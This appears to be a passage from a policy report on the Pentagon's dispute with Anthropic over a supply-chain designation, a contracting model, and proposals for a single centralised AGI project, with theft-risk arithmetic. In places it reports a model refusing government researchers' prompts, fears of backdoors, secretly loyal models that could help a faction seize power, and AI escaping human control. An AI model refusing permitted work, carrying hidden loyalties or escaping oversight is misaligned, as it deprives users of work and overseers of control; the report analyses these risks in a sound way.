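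Both courts agreed that the department could refuse to buy from Anthropic. The designation also stopped other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The government said its ordinary powers would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Judge Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules do deal with risky subcontractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the Washington designation as in force. However, Steptoe found in October that the department had still not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the designation broadly.

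### What a supplier can change after delivery

Both cases raised a factual question that matters to any customer, namely what a supplier can still do to a model once it runs inside the customer's own system. In his memo Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also feared hidden "backdoors" and a gradual decline as Anthropic introduced new data.

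The head of Anthropic's public sector business answered in a sworn declaration that Anthropic has no access to the model after handing it over to the department or its main contractor. It cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The weights of a deployed model do not change by themselves, and Anthropic cannot patch them like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the department and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. A safeguard in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything.

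| What Anthropic could do | Claude on Anthropic's own service | Claude Gov in the Pentagon's systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch the model off | Yes, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | No |
| Read requests | Yes, within its retention rules | No |
| Replace the running version | Yes, at any time | Only if the department accepts the new one |
| Train the model to refuse certain tasks | Yes, before release | Yes, before delivery |
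| Withhold the next version | Yes | Yes |

The government did not rebut this evidence, and it stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had a way in. Judge Lin concluded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only concern specific to Anthropic was that the department did not trust it, and she did not think that was enough.

The D.C. Circuit based its decision on what happens before delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. MeriTalk reports that Katsas wrote that the department reasonably worried a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. The court cited tasks that Claude had already refused for government users and the uncertainty over the operation abroad.

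There was little evidence of refusals. In the main example, described in Judge Lin's order, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Nobody seems to have shown that Claude Gov ever refused a military task. But the majority was concerned about what Anthropic might do with a future model, and past performance can't fully resolve that concern.

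Testing can answer some of it. Enough test requests will probably expose a rare fault. For example, 3,000 representative prompts would have about a 95 percent chance of catching a model that refused one battlefield request in 1,000. But even a million prompts could miss a refusal that occurs only in a situation nobody thought to test. Every supplier's model has this problem, including models whose developers have signed an "any lawful use" term, because models can refuse or fail in ways nobody intended.

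The department had already removed a supplier's most dangerous powers by running its own copy of Claude, a protection that a hospital buying Claude directly from Anthropic lacks. The department still depended on Anthropic for the next model, which left a milder form of the hold-up that OpenAI faced with Azure.

### A model of contractors and employees

Would the Pentagon do better to build its AI with its own staff? *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks a similar question about prisons, schools and other public services. In its model, one manager runs a service for the government under a contract that fixes a basic service and a price. The manager can also put effort into two kinds of change that the contract is too vague to forbid or require.

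Effort e cuts costs by c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i improves quality, and the improvement is worth β(i) after any extra running cost. The two efforts together cost e + i. Both sides can see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it to a court, so quality here is non-contractible. A prison contract can require a certain number of guards, but it can't enforceably specify how good they are.

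The ideal levels of effort maximise society's net gain, c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i. Each kind of effort should rise until a small increase adds only an equal amount of benefit, so c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1. The prime mark means the change per extra unit of effort.

A private contractor controls the prison and can cut costs without asking anyone, so it keeps all the savings c(e) and ignores the loss of quality b(e). To be paid more for a better service, it needs the government's agreement, and the two split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i, which gives c′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 2. It cuts costs too much because it ignores b(e), and improves quality too little because it gets only half of β(i).

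A manager employed by the government needs its permission for both kinds of change. The government can also replace the manager and still carry out part of the manager's idea. If a share λ of the gain depends on keeping the manager, the two bargain over that share and the manager gets half of it. With λ = 0.8, the manager gets 40 percent of the gain and maximises 0.4 × [c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i. The manager takes account of the harm from cutting costs but has only a weak incentive to do anything new.

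Suppose c(e) = 4√e, β(i) = 4√i and b(e) = ke, where k is the quality lost per unit of cost-cutting effort. The marginal saving from effort is then 2/√e. The contractor cuts costs until this equals 1, at e = 4, which saves 8 and does 4k of harm. It also chooses i = 1, which improves quality by 4. After subtracting the 5 units of effort, the total is 8 − 4k + 4 − 5 = 7 − 4k. The employee cuts costs until 0.4 × (2/√e − k) = 1, so √e = 2/(2.5 + k), and chooses i = 0.64, which improves quality by 3.2.

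| | Cost saving | Harm to quality | Quality improvement | Effort | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 0.5, ideal | 5.33 | 0.89 | 8.00 | 5.78 | 6.67 |
| k = 0.5, contractor | 8.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| k = 0.5, employee | 2.67 | 0.22 | 3.20 | 1.08 | 4.56 |
| k = 0.9, ideal | 4.21 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 5.11 | 6.11 |
| k = 0.9, contractor | 8.00 | 3.60 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 3.40 |
| k = 0.9, employee | 2.35 | 0.31 | 3.20 | 0.99 | 4.26 |

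(Some rows differ from their totals by 0.01 because of rounding.) Contracting out is better than using an employee at k = 0.5, about equal at k = 0.64, and worse at k = 0.9. Neither reaches the ideal. The contractor is always cheaper, but its quality can be higher or lower than the employee's. At k = 0.1 its improvements outweigh its corner-cutting, so its service is better as well as cheaper.

### How far the model fits the Pentagon

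Hart and colleagues suggested that their model might help explain defence procurement, but they did not discuss AI. Applying it to AI suppliers is this report's inference.

The model's main idea applies well here. A developer can save money by testing less, employing fewer safety staff or serving a smaller AI model, and a contract can forbid only some of this. A commander wants an AI model that behaves sensibly in situations nobody foresaw, but a court can't enforce that requirement. When such savings do a lot of damage, k is high and in-house work looks better. The department's own tests reduce k, because it can make anything it can measure before accepting an AI model a condition of acceptance.

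But the Pentagon never complained that Anthropic was cutting corners. Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". The contract also stated the disputed terms explicitly, so the dispute did not come from a gap in the contract.

The model doesn't allow for a supplier that refuses a use on principle. Its contractor cares only about money and effort, so the two sides always agree on a price when there is something to gain from a deal. Suppose Claude is worth 100 to the department across the uses Anthropic allows, and would be worth 5 more if Anthropic also allowed the two it prohibits. If the department walks away, it loses the 100 because it can't also have the 5. That makes sense if a rival's unrestricted model is worth more than 100, and Hegseth did say he had many other vendors. It also makes sense if the exclusions reduce the 100 because, as the department argued in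 court, officers can't rely on a tool whose maker might object. Michael's email of 4 March, which described the two sides as close to a deal, suggests he didn't think the exclusions reduced Claude's value much.

Hart and colleagues also assume that both sides agree on what counts as quality. Anthropic regarded an AI model that won't select human targets as safer, but the department regarded it as defective. The basic version of their economic model also assumes that the official who buys the service acts faithfully for society. This is doubtful for surveillance, because the citizens being watched would bear the harm. If the department built its own AI model, no supplier could refuse on those citizens' behalf. The department's employees could still object, but the government can replace them, which is why employees have little bargaining power in the economic model.

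### Other ways to equip the Pentagon

The department had never depended on Anthropic alone. In 2025 it had also made agreements of up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to an analysis on Mondaq, which republishes legal commentary, Anthropic's rivals moved quickly after the ban to offer their models for defence and classified work. The news site Nextgov reported in July 2026 that GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users and that the department planned to add more models.

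The department can drop one of several suppliers without stopping work if it has tested the others on the same tasks and kept its software portable. It had not done enough of this by February, since it needed up to six months to replace Claude. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Contractors had to rebuild internal tools around other models and certify that they no longer used Claude.

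Having several suppliers protects the department less if they might all refuse for the same reason. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Their companies accept the department's business, but these companies all recruit from the same small group of researchers, so a use that one company's staff won't work on may be hard to staff elsewhere. Even OpenAI, the replacement supplier, seems to have wanted some limits. Its deal reportedly included a "safety layer", though Amodei dismissed this to his staff as "safety theater".

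The ban may also make good suppliers harder to find. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's petition warned that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. If a contract would earn a company $50 million in profit, but a designation would cost it $1 billion in profit elsewhere, the company does better to decline the contract when it thinks the chance of a designation is above 5 percent. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has checked the figure. It still listed its shares in November at a value of about $1.5 trillion, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports, but a smaller firm might not survive such losses.

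An open-weight model would remove the supplier's veto. The department would have the same control over its copy as a hospital that hosts its own, and it could train away any refusals. But it would have to employ the engineers to do this and carry out all the safety work itself. Foreign militaries would have the same weights and could search them for weaknesses. The model could also contain hidden faults. Michael raised this fear about Claude, and the department would have better grounds for it if the model came from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

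If the government built its own model, the department would control training as well, but it might lose some of the gains from a contractor's improvements. In the calculation above, the employee had the larger net gain at k = 0.9, but only because both had the same modest scope for improving quality. If improvements were twice as valuable, so that β(i) = 8√i, the contractor's net gain would be 12.4 and the employee's 11.9. This is probably the more realistic case, because AI models have improved very quickly, and it favours buying even when a contractor's cost-cutting does a lot of damage.

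The result changes again if the government can't easily replace its researchers. When λ = 1, the employee keeps half of every gain, has as much reason to improve quality as the contractor does, and reaches 13.9. The best AI researchers are hard to replace, but a government could benefit from this only if it could pay them a large share of what their ideas were worth, and few public pay scales allow that.

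## Proposals for a single AGI project

Some proposals would have one organisation develop AGI for a whole country or alliance, with governments merging other projects into it or shutting them down. This goes much further than the Pentagon training its own model, which would join a field that already includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others. Nobody has built a single project of this kind, so the case for and against it rests on designs, historical comparisons and argument.

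### Four designs

The best-known design copies the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The US government would own, fund and direct the project. Gibbons (2026) reports in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a programme in 2024. The government might not need to buy any company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, might let the president claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model. She adds that this might require approval from Congress or the courts.

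A second proposal is to model the project on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states jointly fund and control. CERN has little need for secrecy, but an AGI laboratory would have to protect its weights and methods while employing people from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, considers this security risk a serious weakness. He also doubts that an international laboratory could keep up with private companies, or that its existence would persuade powerful countries to give up their own projects.

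Another design is modelled on Intelsat, a treaty organisation that built a global satellite network. Member countries were its shareholders, and their votes depended largely on how much they invested in the system and used it. In a second chamber, each country had one vote. The United States dominated at first but lost influence over time. Members earned a return, and Intelsat later became a private company. It never had a monopoly, because the Soviet Union and its allies set up a rival called Intersputnik.

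Bostrom prefers to leave AGI with private companies and encourage people, funds and governments worldwide to buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. He calls this open global investment, and it works with one company or several.

| Design | Who owns it | Who pays | Who runs it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | One government | Its taxpayers | Officials, probably with contractors | Puts great power in one government's hands |
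| CERN | Member governments | Their taxpayers | An international staff | Keeping secrets, moving fast |
| Intelsat | Member governments, by investment | Members, who expect a return | A treaty organisation, with contractors | Slow to negotiate |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Mostly private investors | Company managers | The host government may break its promises |

Bostrom's main argument is that shares in the project would give many powerful people a financial reason to keep it out of any one government's hands. He also argues that shares would spread the benefits more evenly than a national project would. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population, so if they owned the project equally and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient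 would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of company shares worldwide.

That comparison is more accurate about money than about control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares have one vote each and special shares have 1,000. If founders held 1 percent of the company in special shares and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom's numbers are only an illustration, and he would like votes to be spread widely, but founders usually ask for this kind of voting control before they sell shares to the public.

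He also suggests giving foreign governments a physical way to enforce the deal. Nine countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signal to the company's data centres, which would run only while at least four signals arrived. It would therefore take six countries to shut them down if the United States seized the company. The American government would have to agree to this beforehand, and it would have little apparent reason to do so if it were tempted to seize the company.

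*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, considers a scenario in which AGI quickly designs far more capable systems, and the first project to build it gets so far ahead that it can dictate terms to everyone else. That project would in effect be a world government, which company law was never designed for. A chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. In this scenario Forethought favours a project led by several democratic governments, under a temporary agreement that they must renegotiate after a fixed period, as Intelsat's members did. Each country's share of the votes would be weighted and fixed in advance, so that no country could outvote the rest by creating millions of digital citizens.

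Forethought also concedes that a private company is the least likely of the candidates to become a world government, because its own government could take it over first. The disagreement with Bostrom therefore depends largely on how fast AGI changes the balance of power. Courts and shareholders have time to act if the change takes years, but charters and share ownership don't offer much protection if it takes weeks.

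### What the Genesis Mission is

In February 2025 the US Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons notes. That November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which Wright's department leads and which has also been compared to the Manhattan Project. The department describes it in *The Genesis Mission* (2025) as an initiative to build the world's most powerful scientific platform. It connects national laboratories, universities and companies, and gives researchers access to supercomputers and AI models.

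The Genesis Mission aims to double, within a decade, the productivity of the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on research each year. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the mission received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in its first year. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes one batch of 12 awards, worth $159 million in total, for subjects such as fusion energy, rare earths and chip design. The teams usually keep their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them.

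The Genesis Mission is a large research programme that uses AI. It does not own the leading AI companies or stop them from competing, and its partners supply it with models and computing. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. OpenAI's October 2025 promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services was about 33 times the two sums combined.

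Congress has not treated the Genesis Mission as a Manhattan Project either. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee's draft allowed about $468 million for work related to Genesis. In late November 2026 the department was still running on the previous year's budget. The mission's director, Darío Gil, has denied reports that his office was diverting money from other research to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

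### Calls to nationalise, and the replies

Several people proposed in 2026 that the American government should own part or all of the AI companies. In June Trump said the government might take stakes in them. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund" and reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. OpenAI reportedly discussed a 5 percent stake, but a source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump pointed to Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the shares and got no seat on the board.

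A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking. The stake would give the public some of the profits without changing who trains the models, keeps the weights or decides what to release. It would also give the government a reason to regulate the company leniently. If a safety rule delayed a model and cut the company's value by $10 billion, the government's stake would lose $500 million. If the government owned the company outright, it would bear the whole loss and would also be regulating itself.

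The security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made a more conditional proposal in The Guardian in August, which InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) summarises in Ukrainian. They argue that if investors decide OpenAI and Anthropic cannot cover their costs, the United States should consider nationalising them, because the laboratories are valuable to society even if the businesses fail. They think failure is plausible because each model is very expensive and out of date within months, while Chinese open-weight models may be only months behind. A government might pay little for the failed companies, but it would also take on the costs that made them fail.

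In October Spencer Ackerman argued for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) on grounds of danger, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. The position of Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, is less clear. Mint's *Palantir’s Karp joins Altman, Amodei, Musk in calling for AI guardrails* reports that he called for nationalising AI laboratories. But Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reads the same round of interviews as an accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI want government involvement so they can shed legal liabilities, and notes that Karp's own book advocates partnership between the state and software companies.

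Il Foglio criticises a call by Italy's Five Star Movement for "state-run" AI because it conflates having the government build AI with keeping the country's data under its own control. A country that only wants control of its data could use a private company, or run an open-weight model on local computers, such as a hospital's own.

Adam Thierer replied to the early proposals in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He argues that every revolution in communications brings demands for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. In *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Techdirt, 2026), Mike Masnick accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy because they used to call Democrats socialists. That is a fair complaint about the politicians, but it has no bearing on whether public ownership would work. Thierer's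 historical pattern is more relevant, though it will not persuade Ackerman, who thinks AI is more like bombs than telephones.

### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several in terms of racing, concentration of power and security against theft. By "Western" they mean mostly American.

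Competing developers have a reason to release models quickly and spend less time on safety. A single project would remove that pressure within its own country, though its teams might still race each other. But competition can also improve safety. Rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. Hugging Face's detection of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows the value of outsiders who can notice a problem and are free to announce it. Regulation could also slow a race among several companies without merging them.

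The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. A longer lead would give the United States more time to spend on safety, but China might respond by merging its own projects. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and would gain another six by pooling all its chips in one project. It could then pause for up to a year and still finish first. But if China gained eight months from its own merger, the American lead would shrink to four. A single project might also suffer from bureaucracy and have fewer new ideas, and a government that had justified it as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

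Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. When there are several developers, each has to sell good models to keep up with the others, so the rest of the world gets access to something close to the best. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could, if only because those companies would have to share the president's attention. And there would be fewer independent experts to discover whether someone had trained the models to be secretly loyal to a person or faction. Such secret loyalties could help a small group seize power.

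In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Anthropic could refuse a contract term and OpenAI could take the work. If a government project were the only developer, no supplier could refuse a general who wanted a model for mass surveillance, and Congress would have no rival expert to consult. Gibbons points out that company chiefs already make release decisions that could harm millions, and compares this with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. A Manhattan Project for AGI could give both powers to the same person.

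### The theft calculation

Security seems to be the easiest argument to make for a single project. Each extra copy of the weights must be guarded, as the account of Claude on several clouds showed. If three independent projects each have a 10 percent chance of theft over some period, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. By this measure, a single project is safer if its own risk over the same period is lower than that.

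That is a large margin, but merging uses up some of it. Suppose each of the three projects faces ten serious attempts, each with about a 1.05 percent chance of success, which gives each project a 10 percent risk. If all 30 attempts are aimed at one project with the same defences, its risk is 27 percent, the same as the combined risk across the three. If pooled money and government help halve each attempt's chance of success, the risk falls to about 15 percent. But if the project's importance also doubles the number of attempts to 60, the risk returns to 27 percent.

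The single project would probably also have the stronger model, so a theft would do more damage. The table shows how low its risk of theft must be to keep the expected damage no higher than that of the three projects, assuming a second or third theft would add no damage.

| Damage from a theft at the single project, relative to a theft at one of three | Its risk must stay below |
| --- | --- |
| The same | 27% |
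| 1.5 times | 18% |
| Twice | 14% |
| Three times | 9% |

If a theft from the single project would do three times as much damage as a theft from one of the smaller projects, the single project has to be slightly better protected than each of them, even though it would attract all the attackers.

The calculation also assumes that the three thefts are independent. They would not be, because the developers rent from the same cloud providers, use chips from the same maker and recruit from the same pool of researchers. In 2026 one testing firm's faulty environment exposed four developers. Suppose that half of each project's 10 percent risk comes from a shared weakness, which has a 5 percent chance of exposing all three at once. Each project's separate risk is then about 5.3 percent. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95 × 0.947³, or about 19 percent, so the single project is safer on this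 measure if its risk is below 19 percent, rather than 27. If every risk were shared, its risk would have to be below 10 percent. Shared weaknesses therefore make several projects look better on this measure, but they also raise the chance of losing all three models together, from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent.

Thieves also choose their targets. Three projects with theft risks of 20, 5 and 5 percent have about the same combined risk as three at 10 percent, but most of the possible improvement is at the weakest one. Making the two stronger projects perfectly secure would only lower the chance of a theft from 28 to 20 percent. Several readers who commented on Hadshar and Davidson's essay made this point, which is a good argument for a minimum standard that applies to every developer. Hadshar and Davidson think the American government could provide or require strong security at several companies,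 though they say they are not experts on this.

They suspect that merging projects would do more to stop less skilled thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive. That seems right, because criminals who can't break into a better-protected site will mostly give up, while a government that fears losing an arms race will spend more.

### The verdict and the objections

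Hadshar and Davidson conclude that nobody should be confident either way about centralising AGI development. Their best guess is that it would be harmful overall, because the extra concentration of power would be extreme and the gains in safety and security would probably be small. They say they could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure enough, if regulation fails to slow the race among companies, or if China is unable to speed up. They also think that how well the projects are run matters more than how many there are.

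Critics of a single project reject the claim that one will emerge anyway. Larger training runs favour fewer developers, but not necessarily only one. If AGI cost $100 billion to develop and earned $250 billion, two projects could each develop it, split the revenue equally and make a profit. The government can also get what it needs through contracts, as it does with aircraft makers.

Readers objected strongly to the essay. One compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic, so that more projects mean more draws. If each of three projects has a 5 percent chance of building a system that escapes human control, the chance that at least one does is about 14 percent. This calculation uses the same formula as the theft estimate and has the same weakness, which is that it assumes the projects' risks are independent. If all three rely on the same safety methods,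 they will mostly succeed or fail together, and the extra projects will add less risk. But an AI that escapes control can't be recalled, so the objection matters even when the added risk is small.

Another reader pointed out that the conclusion depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Human power over AI is dangerous only if humans keep control of it. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 percent, and they admit they have not modelled the trade-off. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent could accept all their other premises and still prefer a single project that can pause. The size of this risk seems to be the central disagreement, and better institutional design would not resolve it.

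Some readers thought that a single project would greatly slow progress, and saw this as an advantage. One cited nuclear fusion, where progress stalled after many competing designs gave way to one heavily funded approach. Others answered that fusion stalled because the materials it needed did not exist yet. Another reader doubted that the present American administration would put careful people in charge. This objection is more about timing than centralisation, but a government can't set up a project without deciding who will run it.

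One criticism of the method is that comparing one project with several on the same date makes the single project look riskier, because its model may be more capable by then. Comparing them at the same level of capability would be fairer, though the faster project would have had less time to prepare its defences.

### Safeguards inside a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should centralise AGI, but asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it does. Her proposals draw on interviews with experts and on other risky industries. The first ones aim to ensure that bad news reaches the project's leaders. Technical teams would report to them at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and each time "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more chips, grew by a set factor. By her account, OpenAI, Anthropic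 and Google DeepMind used factors of two, four and six respectively in 2025. Over a 64-fold increase, those factors would produce six, three and two reports.

Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies use to alert the president. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

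Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. Extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board, so a saboteur could not delay the project for long. A similar rule for tests would have let one worried engineer at OpenAI respond to the alarm of June 2026 by stopping the test before arguing about it.

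Before each major step, such as starting a training run or letting a model help with research, the teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to agree, and Congress would give the board legal power to refuse. One precedent Hastings-Woodhouse cites is the board that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can come from one party. If the AGI board had five seats, the same party limit and a four-vote requirement, the president's party could not approve a dangerous step alone. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's, so her rules would probably mean long pauses.

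Some of the other proposals are meant to keep the project from deceiving itself. An internal audit team would look for failures in its safety methods, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. A team independent of the AGI developers would track China's progress, so that it had no reason to exaggerate the threat. The project would also limit how much AI could speed up the research, so that human checking could keep pace. It would fund technology to verify an international agreement to slow down, in case one became necessary.

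These safeguards deal mainly with accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to judging technical safety and largely leaves the risk of concentrated power out of her report, although she wants the project to plan for an attempted coup by its own members. The board would also need others to enforce its refusals, and Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a convincing account of what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

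Their own suggestion is to limit the project to the first, most expensive stage of training and to testing the result for safety. Several private companies would get access to models close to the project's best, adapt them and sell them. The hospital could still choose among competing summarisers, although one organisation would have trained the model they all use.

Giving several companies copies of the model's weights would reduce the project's power over customers but make theft more likely. If five companies each had an independent 10 percent chance of having their copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 percent, compared with 27 percent for three separate developers facing the same risk. The project could instead keep the weights on its own computers and let the companies adapt and use them remotely, but then it could cut off any of them.

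The companies would also face hold-up, because they would adapt their products to models that only the project could supply. A law that forced the project to sell to everyone at a published price would protect them better. As Hadshar and Davidson note, though, such rules are policy, which a government can reverse more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

### Whether AGI would be one system at all

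All these designs assume that some organisation will build a system called AGI. The engineer Eric Drexler challenged this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that AI develops as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services help to develop new ones. The whole collection could eventually do anything people can do, and improve quickly, without any single system that has goals of its own. General ability would belong to the collection, just as an economy can make an aircraft although no single worker can.

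In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether one project could suddenly overtake the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI that improved its own design would become better at improving it, and the gains might compound so fast that a small team's system left everyone else behind. Hanson replied that powerful systems need many separate innovations, which come from many places and spread through trade, copying and people changing jobs. He thought the whole economy might speed up, but no single project would leave it behind.

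In 2017 Yudkowsky claimed some support for his view from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, without studying human games. It had a simpler design than the version that had beaten a human champion, and surpassed that version within days. Hanson replied that one good tool for one narrow kind of problem is little evidence of how many tools broad competence requires.

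Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a more recent version of the ecosystem view in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argued that general ability might first appear in a group of AI agents that have different skills and are not AGIs individually. At the hospital, one company's agent might retrieve the records, another's summarise them, and a third's check the doses and order the drugs. Testing each agent separately could miss a failure that only the combination produces. They want safety researchers to test how such groups behave together, and they propose controlled markets in which agents trade under rules on identity, reputation and auditing.

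The record so far partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky and others who expected general systems can point out that one model now writes software, answers legal questions and summarises patient records, whereas Drexler's account suggested many specialised ones. Hanson can point out that no developer has kept a long lead. If Schneier and Sanders are right that open-weight models trail the best by only months, innovations are still spreading quickly. Companies also combine models from different developers, as Cursor did.

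The most useful evidence would be how far ahead the leading developer is over time. If rivals keep matching the best model within about six months, even as AI does more of the research, that favours Hanson's account. If the gap grows from six months to nine and then to fifteen, Yudkowsky's becomes more likely. AI's ability to improve itself was one reason for the calls to slow down that Mint reported in September, so this test may not take long. Another sign would be a leading developer no longer selling its best model and using it only for its own research. Outsiders would then need access to unreleased models to measure the true gap.

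Researchers could also compare one strong model with a group of cheaper models from several developers, giving both the same long tasks and equal budgets. If the groups consistently did better across many kinds of work, that would support the ecosystem view. A single project would then control less than its designers intend, because general ability could emerge among the agents that other companies built and connected. If the single model did better and its lead kept growing, dividing AGI among several companies might only postpone the concentration of power that Hadshar and Davidson fear.
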